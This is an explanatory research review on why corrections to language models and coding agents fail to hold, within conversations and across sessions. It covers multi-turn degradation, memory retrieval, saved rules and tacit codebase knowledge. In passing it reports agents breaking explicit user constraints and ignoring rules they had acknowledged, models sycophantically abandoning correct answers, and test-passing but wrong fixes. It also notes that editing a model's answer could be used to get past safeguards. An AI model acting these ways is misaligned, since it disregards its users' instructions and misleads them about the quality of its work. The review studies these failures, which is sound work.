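Whether an error survives correction depends more on the content of the feedback and the difficulty of the repair than on the model's generation. The worst row includes some of the newest models, and Claude 3.7 did well once it had a list of what was missing. Feedback and difficulty partly overlap, because feedback that contains the fix makes the repair easy.

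If a user tells a current leading model exactly what is wrong and what the correct answer is, the next reply will probably be right about nine times in ten, or somewhat more often. This is an estimate, since nobody has measured this exact situation. The true rate could be higher, because models have improved since the ones in the first three rows. It could also be lower, because planted errors are small and self-contained, and because a model may correct its own mistakes less readily than another model's. When an answer has to meet a long list of requirements, two or three rounds of correction are normal. When the user can describe only a symptom of a fault somewhere in a large program, the agent is more likely than not to need more than two reports.

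There is much less evidence on whether a correction holds once the model has accepted it. Most of these tests end as soon as the answer is right. In the spreadsheet example, the test would end when the assistant added up April to June, and nobody would ask for the second quarter twenty minutes later. The closest figure is the 11.4% of working features that later broke, but it covers all the features the agents had got working, including those that had never needed correction.

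## Why do corrections fail to hold within a conversation?

After a user corrects a model, the context contains both the mistake and the correction, and both affect the next reply. That is one reason corrections fail to hold. Another is that models tend to answer before they have all the details, which puts more mistakes into the context in the first place. Some researchers instead blame misread requests or long conversations, but the evidence for those explanations is weaker. (The causes that Jiang and colleagues checked, such as the model's confidence, explained little.)

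Most of the experiments correct the model only indirectly, by giving it a task bit by bit so that later details contradict guesses it has already made.

### Answering before the details arrive

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split about 600 single-message tasks into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds at most one detail per message. A model could ask for the missing numbers, but it often assumes some and answers.

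Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the message over several turns cut scores by 39% on average, even though the researchers counted a model's best attempt in each split conversation. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, scored 95.1% of what they did with the original wording.

A model can reply differently to the same input, so the researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. If S is the set of ten scores, they define:

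aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Laban and colleagues found that splitting the message across several turns lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on good runs (its aptitude) from 83 to 71, and its score on bad runs from 70 to 20. The gap between the two, which measures unreliability, therefore rose from 13 to about 50. Across all the models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did varied much more from run to run. Turning the randomness setting down to zero didn't help much, because one different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.

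Newer models have the same problem, though perhaps less of it. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5% on four of the six kinds of task. The newest models with published results, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost 13.7 and 16.4 points out of 100 in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). These losses aren't directly comparable with the 33%, because they are points rather than percentages of the original score and because Li and colleagues graded only the final answer.

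If early answers cause the drop, a model that learns to wait should do better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models on conversations in which the assistant puts off answering, or asks for the missing detail, until it has everything. On split maths problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%. It scored 71.5% when all the details came in one message, so waiting closed about two-fifths of the gap at most. (Some of the gain may come from the correct final answers that were also in the training material.)

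A further stage of training closed the rest of the gap by teaching the model to answer at the end of a split conversation as it would have answered the single message. Its score rose to 71.7%. The five models recovered between 75% and 100% of what they had lost. Instructions alone do much less. When Laban and colleagues warned models that details would arrive gradually, performance improved by about 1%. Chen and colleagues tried four methods that didn't involve training, and these had little effect or made performance worse.

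Early answering therefore contributes to the problem, but it probably accounts for less than half of it. A model that has learned to wait still has trouble combining the details at the end.

### The old answer stays in the context

One of Laban's side experiments comes close to an ordinary correction. At the end of a split conversation, the user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists every detail again and asks for another attempt. This raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%. When GPT-4o got the same list in a new conversation, it averaged 90.9%, so the old conversation itself seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

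In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 GPT-5.2 replies in real conversations for material wrongly carried over from the assistant's earlier replies. It flagged 104 (14.3%). In the most common type, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. In one conversation, a user who had code for one way of mapping data asked for a different method. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the old one, which introduced a bug.

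The researchers also compared replies written with the full conversation history against replies written with less of it. Summarizing each earlier assistant reply in one sentence often gave better results than keeping it whole. Removing the assistant's replies altogether lowered quality modestly in the main test, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it a lot.

To test whether the amount of text caused the problem, the researchers took 96 of the flagged replies and replaced the assistant's earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new replies had the problem. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because the replacement also removed the old code that the model could have carried over. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the inserted text as if it had written it, calling it "unrelated garbage text".

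Li and colleagues ran a better test, because they measured whether the task succeeded. They took 2,973 split conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which reversed about a seventh of the drop caused by splitting. On a smaller sample, repeating the word to match the length of the original reply gave almost the same gain as using it once, so shortening the context doesn't explain the effect.

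The small average hides large effects in both directions. On tasks with a plain right or wrong result, the replacement rescued 303 of 595 failures and ruined 195 of 1,329 successes. It helped a lot when the model had to produce commands for other software, and hurt when it had to write code, presumably because earlier code is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its old replies. (Some of the rescued conversations might also have succeeded on a plain second run.)

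### Editing the mistake

A more selective approach is to remove only the faulty part. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the user edits the mistake in the model's answer and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. With ordinary feedback, the user sends a message about the mistake and the model rewrites the whole answer. The paper describes three ways this goes wrong: the model damages parts that were right, it repeats the mistake despite the feedback, or it corrects the mistake but adds new errors in the reasoning that follows.

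They measured all three with logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, so every cell is right or wrong. Each round of feedback named up to four wrong cells and gave the correct values, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Damage was fairly rare, as more than 90% of correct cells survived from one answer to the next. But the models became less likely to fix the cells that the feedback named, with the steepest fall between the fifth and ninth rounds. They also followed through poorly, and by the later rounds were fixing fewer than a tenth of the wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

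Editing in place improved uptake in the later rounds and follow-through in every round. It also raised scores on ordinary problems. The figures below are the shares of problems solved within nine rounds of feedback.

| Test and model | First answer | Message about the mistake | Edited answer sent as a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
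| Hard maths, Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| GPQA science, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| GPQA science, Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 27% | 52% | 53% |

On the science questions, sending the edited answer as a message still gave most of the benefit, even though it leaves all the old text in the context. So for those questions, having the correction already worked into the answer mattered more than removing the mistake. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, made the edits and may account for some of the improvement.

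The researchers also asked 15 people, who had each written at least one paper in English, to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated editing the text directly above sending messages on all five questions, with the biggest difference in how tired they felt. Some complained that when they sent messages, the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected and undid changes they had accepted. Participants gave the highest ratings to a version that allowed both methods. Many would restructure the text with messages and then fix the details by hand. Most commercial providers don't let outside software continue a reply from an edited version, so the editing method isn't widely available.

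### Did the model misread the request?

Liu and colleagues think the main problem is that models misunderstand what people want. A finance user who writes "what about April?" could mean that the year starts in April, or that the total should include one more month. Liu and colleagues argue that a model falls back on what an average user would mean, and may treat a new detail as agreement with its last guess. They say neither a bigger model nor better training can solve the problem alone, because the conversation doesn't contain the information the model needs.

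Laban's results don't fit this well. By the last message of a split conversation, the user has supplied everything, and models do nearly as well with those same pieces in a single message as with the original. The information is there, and models fail to use it. Chen and colleagues also recovered most of the loss through training, without telling the models anything about a particular user's habits. (Liu and colleagues describe the loss in Laban's data as about 60% for every model. That appears to be roughly the share of the score that models kept.)

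The paper's main evidence comes from adding a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The mediator follows rules drawn from past failures. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't approved an answer is unhappy with it. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. But the model that does the task sees only the rewritten request, and removing the old answers could itself explain the gain.

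GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% with the mediator, but it scored 84.4% on the same four kinds of task in Laban's experiment, where it received a plain list of what the user had said. The experiments differ in some details, including the order in which the user revealed information, so the ten-point difference isn't exact. Still, it is hard to attribute much of the mediator's benefit to interpreting the user's habits when a list with no interpretation does at least as well.

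Liu and colleagues argue more convincingly that the models haven't just lost track of the facts. Adding Mem0, a tool that stores and retrieves facts from a conversation, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found that models did worse on questions split across turns, even when they could look up documents. Misreading may matter more outside the laboratory, because Laban's simulated user always supplies every detail eventually and many real users don't.

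### Do corrections wear off as a conversation gets longer?

In Choi's puzzles, the models' uptake of feedback fell over the rounds. The older conversation history may have interfered, but the errors left after nine rounds were also probably the hardest ones. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues repeated each round with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. The older history helped models keep what was already right, but it made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing errors that nobody had pointed out. Its effect on errors that had been pointed out varied, and for Llama it helped at first and hurt later. These results are too mixed to support a general rule.

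Other results suggest that most of the loss comes early. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, then roughly levelled off. Follow-ups aren't corrections, though, and they may just be harder to answer. Laban and colleagues found that splitting a message into two pieces was enough to make models less reliable, and that splitting it further made little difference. When Li and colleagues replaced single assistant replies, the effect barely depended on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation.

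All of these conversations are short by current standards. Most of Laban's tasks fit in 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what Claude Code can hold in context. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model will follow a correction a user made three hours earlier in an agent session, when the harness may already have dropped it from the context.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

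Deleting the oldest or newest text won't reliably help if the harmful reply could be anywhere. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one assistant reply at a time. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is somewhat too high, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and when they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. About a tenth of the replacements made the result worse.

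This method also needs the right answer to check against. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a way to find the fault when the user has only rejected a result. Suppose someone booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records it as "before 6 p.m." Every flight it then suggests will be wrong. The assistant can tell from the user's rejection that something is wrong, but not which recorded requirement is at fault.

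Their system, Loci, keeps a list of possible flights and estimates how likely each one is to be what the user wants, allowing for the chance that some requirements are wrong. The score of requirement i is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

cᵢ = Σ b(x)[1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability of flight x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if the flight meets the requirement as recorded and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three flights remain after the rejection, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "before 6 p.m." rules out the first two, it scores 0.9. If "direct flights only" rules out only the third, it scores 0.1, so the departure time requirement is more likely to be wrong. Loci deletes a requirement with a very high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score, and keeps the rest.

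In simulations with many planted errors, the item Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations between models, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer, depending on the subject. However, it needs a list of possible answers and a user who answers its questions correctly. The need for a list makes it better suited to finding flights than to writing essays, because nobody can list every essay a user might accept.

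### When the user is wrong

Models also have the opposite fault of giving up correct answers too easily, as *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* found. Suppose a single way of questioning had both of the effects measured there, correcting 62% of wrong answers and overturning 36% of right ones. Used on 100 answers of which 80 were right, it would fix about 12 wrong answers and overturn about 29 right ones, leaving 63 right. Questioning every answer would help only if more than about 37% were wrong to begin with. A confident false correction might do more damage than a vague query, or it might do less because a specific claim is easier to check.

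Training a model to accept every correction would make this worse. On any disputed point, the model would be right exactly as often as the user. That is fine for the start of the company's financial year, which the user knows and the model doesn't. But if the user misread a cell and insisted on the wrong total for April to June, the model would accept the error even though it could add up the figures again. A useful model has to tell these cases apart, which takes judgment about the task as well as willingness to change.

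A correction can fail to hold even after a model accepts it. Editing a model's answer in place nearly forces it to accept a correction, because the correction is already part of the answer. Yet the models in Choi's puzzles sometimes overwrote a corrected cell when they came back to it, and they still missed many of the correction's consequences. Choi and colleagues also warn of a safety risk, since someone could write harmful instructions into a model's answer to get past its safeguards.

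Training a model in one conversational habit can easily make it overdo that habit. After the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues' models tended to keep holding back from answering even when they had all the details, and a second stage was needed to fix this. In a small test, the finished version of Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate when a simulated user gave false numbers and later corrected them as when the user had been right all along, even though its training dealt with missing details rather than corrections.

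### Starting again

Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new conversation when one goes wrong, and to put all the requirements in the first message. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the requirements in one message and 59.1% when they were spread over several. Repeating every earlier detail with each new message in the same conversation raised the lower score only to 65.3%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the 33% drop in newer ones suggests that a single full message is still the better choice.

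They also suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new conversation. This is quicker, but the 90.9% comes from lists of the user's own details, not from summaries a model wrote during a failed conversation. Liu's mediator did something similar and recovered only part of the loss, so it makes sense to check the summary before using it, particularly for guesses the model has listed as requirements.

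The finance user would open a new conversation and write that the financial year starts in April, so the first quarter is April to June and the second is July to September. The new context would not contain the old January-to-March total, but it would also lack any other corrections the user had made that afternoon, unless the user copied them across.

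## Do corrected errors return in later sessions?

Corrected errors often return in a new session. In the most direct test so far, agents that had fixed a mistake made the same type of mistake again about as often as agents that had never had it pointed out. Saving the lesson helps, but agents still break many saved rules, including rules in their context at the time.

That evidence comes from experiments. Records of real use are harder to interpret because they show that developers object to much of what agents do, but not how often they are repeating an earlier objection.

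### Objections in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The developers had saved their conversations with the agents using logging tools and made the logs public. GPT-5.4 read each session in full and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, quoting the session as evidence. A second pass removed every episode that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

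In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation even after the developer had repeatedly told them not to. The 38% covers only these episodes, so it doesn't measure how often agents break rules overall.

The log records how the problem was resolved for only 1,504 episodes (9%). In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The 91% is less informative than it looks because the researchers found the episodes by searching for objections, which would usually miss errors that an agent fixed before the developer commented.

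The researchers also compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. The probability that a session had at least one episode was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not.

These numbers might seem to show that agents don't learn from correction, but differences between repositories could produce them too. Suppose half of all sessions come from difficult repositories, where 60% of sessions have an episode, and half from easy ones, where 20% do. Suppose also that no session has any effect on the next. Three-quarters of the sessions with an episode then come from difficult repositories, compared with one-third of the sessions without one. The chance of an episode in the next session is:

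after a session with an episode: ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.50

after a session without one: ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.2 ≈ 0.33

This is almost the gap that Tang and colleagues found. A repository might be "difficult" because the code is hard, because the sessions are long, or because its developer complains in the chat when others would quietly fix the code. Even an agent that never repeated a corrected mistake would produce the same figures if it kept making new mistakes in the difficult repositories.

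When two neighbouring sessions both had episodes, the second was 4.1 times as likely as usual to have a badly formed command if the first had one. In one episode, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, doesn't accept. That user could run into the same error every day until someone saved a note about it. But the category of badly formed commands also includes wrong file paths and other slips, so a second error of this type may not be the same error.

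Tang and colleagues published their labels and session details, so anyone can test the repository explanation by shuffling the order of sessions within each repository and repeating the comparison. If the gap stayed the same size, differences between repositories would explain it. If it shrank, something must link neighbouring sessions, though that might only be unfinished work. But to find out whether corrected errors return, a researcher would need to know what each correction said, whether a later task gave the agent a chance to repeat the mistake, and whether the correction was in its context at the time. The cleanest design would include the correction in a random selection of later sessions and omit it from the rest.

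*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection with the same limitation. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts, with more than three times as many sessions as its first release. It classifies pushback as corrections (which redirect the agent or supply missing information), rejections of the agent's work, or reports that something is broken. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of prompts. Including the times they interrupted the agent while it was working, the total is 50.2%.

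Some of this is ordinary steering, since a user who supplies a missing detail may not be correcting an error. A model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The sample is also unusual because it includes only developers who work in public repositories and chose to log their sessions with a tool called Entire, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. Sessions in which the user threw away all of the agent's work are probably missing. Tang's sample includes 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent.

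### The same mistake in a new session

An experiment can control what the agent remembers. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the Monday-and-Tuesday test proposed earlier, using security holes in short Python programs. The coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code first wrote code that worked but was insecure. The researchers then showed each agent the security tests it had failed, without naming the problem, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the holes.

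After up to six unrelated tasks, each agent got two new tasks prone to the same type of hole, one a variant of the original problem and the other a different problem. In a new session, that type of hole appeared in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

The researchers also tried keeping the fix in the same conversation, and asking the agent to write a note about it before the new session. These are the shares of runs with the hole when the new task came straight after the fix:

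| What the agent had from the earlier fix | Variant of the same problem | Different problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it never saw the failure | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| A new session, with memory features on | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| The same conversation | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| A new session and a note written on request | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The agents were able to use the lesson while it was in their context, at least on a similar task. The difference between 18.3% and 13.9% in the last column could be due to chance.

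All three agents ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6, which is much smaller than the leading models. A stronger model might save more lessons without being asked, or might write secure code to begin with. The experiment started with only 14 tasks, which the researchers chose because every agent had got them wrong. The only feedback was a failed test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user explains the mistake.

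A correction changes later work only if someone stores it, the system retrieves it, and the model recognises that it applies and follows it. The correction about the financial year could fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### The correction was never stored

Corrected errors returned in the new sessions that Guo and colleagues tested. Memory features were on, but no agent saved its fix, and the researchers found no trace of one in the 36 later sessions they checked. When the researchers asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. A user who wants a correction to last should therefore ask for a note, then check that it exists.

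Errors can also return because an agent's stored notes are wrong. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that keep a memory of something they wrongly agreed with. Without any correction, one agent, Hermes, failed 36.3% of later tasks on the same subject. The rate fell only to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the stored memory was explicitly edited. A second agent, OpenClaw, showed the same pattern. So if an assistant has a note that the company's financial year starts in April and the company moves to a calendar year, it's better to have the note changed than to mention the new date in passing.

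### The system stored it but didn't retrieve it

Many memory systems store far more text than fits in the context, so they search for entries that resemble the user's latest message and load the best matches. This works well for facts that share words or subjects with the request. But a correction about how to do the work may have little in common with the next task, so the search may miss it.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model playing four users, whose preferences came from anonymised television characters. Each user worked with a personal assistant for 99 sessions covering four months. The users never stated their preferences as settings, and only reacted to what the assistant did. After the sessions, the researchers had the assistant make choices, such as whether to send an unrequested reminder.

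Assistants without memory made the choice the user preferred 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Three search-based memory systems did no better, at about 50%. An assistant that loaded a whole file of notes did so 59.2% of the time. An assistant told the user's preference directly chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

Before the assistant made its choice, the search-based systems had put a preference that applied into the context in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes. In one case, all four stores contained a user's complaint about an unrequested reminder. In a later session, one search system retrieved the old reminder but not the complaint, and the assistant chose to send plenty of reminders.

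Loading a whole file avoids this failure while the file is short. With a larger collection, the agent has to choose what to open, and it may open nothing. Guo and colleagues also tried a library of security advice on tasks from real software projects. They examined 30 tasks in which Codex had written working but insecure code. In 10 of them, Codex had opened none of the library's documents.

In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback on past work improves later answers on tasks other than coding. They took 11 existing collections of tasks, including legal questions, academic writing and stories, and split each into practice tasks and test tasks. A model played the user and commented on the system's answers to the practice tasks. The system then stored the comments, along with any background documents, and answered the test tasks.

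Systems with memory mostly did better than the same model without it, but none of the three specialised memory products consistently beat a plain search over the old conversations and documents. When the request was short and the answer long, as in much creative writing, the model without memory did best. Part of memory's advantage on other tasks may come from retrieving background documents, which would help even if the system learned nothing from the user's comments.

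Ai and colleagues think the products did poorly because their designers built them to store facts. A record of an error in an earlier answer needs different treatment because it is useful as a guide to what the model should do next time. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same records. Still, the explanation fits the case of the unwanted reminder, where the system retrieved the event but not the lesson from it.

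### The model didn't recognise that it applied

A note in the context can still look irrelevant to a new task. In the PRECEPT experiment, 13 of the 28 notes that the agents wrote tied the lesson to the functions or data fields of the task they had just fixed. This probably helps explain why the notes worked on variants of that task but made no clear difference on other tasks. An assistant that writes "the first-quarter sales total covers April to June" might not apply the note when someone asks for first-quarter travel costs.

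Writing the lesson as generally as possible doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues gave the agents all 218 rules from a published guide to secure programming, and the security holes appeared in 24.2% of runs, compared with 27.5% without any advice. With only the relevant rules, the rate was 23.3%, and neither reduction was statistically clear. Rewriting the relevant rule to name the kind of code it applied to, and what had to be true of that code, lowered the rate to 16.7%. Advice written for the specific task lowered it to 6.9%, but writing it requires someone who already knows what the agent will get wrong.

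A useful note therefore includes a condition that the model can match to new work. For example, "This company's financial year starts in April, so use April to June for the first quarter in any report" applies to reports on travel costs as well as sales. It also names the company, which should stop the assistant from applying it to a client with a different financial year.

Assistants also often apply a lesson where it doesn't belong. Some of the simulated users wanted different behaviour at work and in private life. The assistant with the file of notes got both settings right for only 14.4% of these preferences, compared with 21.8% for the assistant without memory. One user had asked it in a private conversation to deal with one task at a time. The system saved this as a general rule, and the assistant then usually followed it in work conversations, where the user wanted related tasks grouped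 together.

### The model read it and didn't follow it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this failure with real corrections. They went through 32 long transcripts of one developer's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which an agent had done something the developer corrected. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The tasks didn't mention the preferences. The researchers then gave six models the developer's preferences in different forms:

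| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories that the Mem0 memory system retrieved | 42.5% |
| All 29 of the developer's rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Agents failed to follow 45% of the preferences even with all the rules in the context, where storage and retrieval couldn't be the problem. Selecting the relevant rules in advance didn't help, so failure to pick them out of the list can't explain much of this. In some runs, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then finished the job without following the rule. All the corrections came from one person, so the exact percentages may not hold for anyone else.

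Li and colleagues saw the same problem outside coding. When they told the assistant which settings the user preferred, it chose the five most difficult settings correctly 96% of the time, but only 59% of its replies then fitted those settings well. One assistant selected the option to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons why it had picked a certain day.

### Turning a correction into a check

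Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, is meant to catch these failures while the agent is working. When a developer writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping," a model first determines whether the request should last beyond the current task. For example, "from now on, be more detailed" would create a rule, but "be detailed this time" wouldn't. The system then determines where the rule applies and compares it with existing rules, so that a new instruction can replace an old one.

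Next, the system tries to write a check for the rule, which in this case inspects the project's files for leftovers before the agent finishes. The system also writes several examples of obeying and breaking the rule, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. The check is used only if the labels match the intended answers and the check classifies every example correctly. If no check passes, the rule stays in use as plain text, provided it is clear.

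In later tasks, the harness runs the checks before an action, after a file changes, or before the final reply. It can block the action, or send the work back for revision up to three times per user message. It can't undo an action that has already happened. A model performs many of the checks, so some judgments will be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the whole process on new tasks. Three simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and ran the agents on other tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, which tests agents on changing information, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one user preference in 99.8% of its responses without memory and in 83.1% with Mem0. Giving the model the relevant TellOnce rules as text reduced the rate to 49.8%, and adding the checks reduced it to 34.7%. Most of the improvement over Mem0 therefore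 came from storing the corrections as clear rules and selecting the right ones.

The checks help more on some tasks than others. In travel planning, they made almost no difference, as the same model broke a preference in 14.3% of responses with the rules as text and 13.6% with checks. Even with the full system, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a preference in 68.8% of its ClawArena responses.

Following the user's preferences more often didn't make the agents noticeably better at the tasks themselves. Luna scored 77.4 on ClawArena without memory and 77.2 with TellOnce. In a separate coding test, where the feedback concerned problems with the work, the quality score for first attempts at new tasks rose only slightly, by 1.8 points for Luna (to 38.2) and 1.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (to 38.6).

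## What does an experienced developer know about a codebase that a coding agent does not?

Developers who have worked on a program for years know many things about it that they have never told an agent, such as why one part has a strange structure, which tests prove little, which fixes the team tried and dropped, and what reviewers will refuse. People gain this working knowledge, called tacit familiarity, through practice and mostly don't write it down. A saved correction gives the agent only the parts that somebody thought to mention. Some of the rest is recorded in old discussions that an agent could read, though people disagree about how much.

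### A fix that had already failed

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of a bug that produced duplicate database results in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A developer added a call to distinct(), which removes duplicates. The change passed all the tests and was accepted into the project. Other developers then noticed that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, and removed it. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that uses Exists(), which only checks whether a matching record exists.

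The same bug appears in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark that gives coding agents real problems from open-source projects. Yu and colleagues gave the bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent added distinct() and passed every test, so its fix counted as successful.

Someone who had worked on Django through those years would probably have recognised the mistake at once. They would remember the earlier attempt, know that the tests miss the PostgreSQL problem, and expect reviewers to raise it. None of this is in the bug report, and even within a team, few people may know it. According to *Rasoi* (2026), which tests diagrams of the changes that agents make, many teams have a small number of people who remember how the whole codebase fits together.

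### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He calls this knowledge a "theory", a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

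His main example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to cover a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored features already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

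Naur says a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Making such a change well depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur argues that nobody can reduce this resemblance to rules.

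New programmers therefore can't learn the theory by reading. They have to work closely with people who already have it, and Naur compares this to learning a musical instrument, much as Patel did forty years later. Naur doesn't say how long it takes. Employers often quote six months for new staff, but that is a rule of thumb for jobs in general, and a large codebase could easily take longer. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes the teaching as a continuing demand on senior staff's time.

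Naur's further claim that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible" seems too strong. His evidence is a few cases he saw himself or heard about from people involved. A language model doesn't work from an explicit list of rules either, so his point about resemblance doesn't show that a model could never learn a program's theory. Large rewrites led by AI agents also suggest that agents can recover a good deal from code. The compiler story is harder to dismiss, because group B had the relevant documents and still misjudged the design.

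### What an agent does instead

Given the Django bug, an agent typically searches the code for words in the report, opens the matching files, and follows the calls between functions. Then it edits the code and runs some tests. It can't read the whole program, since a mature project can have over a million lines of code. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than ten million tokens, or ten times the most Claude Code can hold. So the agent works from a partial picture based on the files it opened, and usually has to rebuild it in the next session. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that 850 SWE-bench tasks come from Django, and that solving one has no effect on a later one.

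Searching works well for finding names, structure and call paths, because these are in the code, but less well for finding the reasons behind them. Code that uses Exists() contains no trace of the failed distinct() fix unless somebody left a comment. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer complains that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, and that "the model has no way to ask" why a colleague wrote something a certain way. This is not true in general, since an agent can ask its user. Some teams in the same study set their agents to pause when they lacked knowledge, so that a person could find a colleague who had it.

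But the agent has to notice that it is missing something. *PRAXIS* (2026), which presents a system for giving agents unwritten knowledge about code, describes a run in which the agent showed no sign of doubt and submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

Agents also have to work out which tests to rely on. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B had got a test to pass on its own work. The agent's change passed the hidden tests that decided its score 72% of the time when it had run the file or module containing them, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project. Picking the right tests seems to help, but 28% of the changes checked that way still failed.

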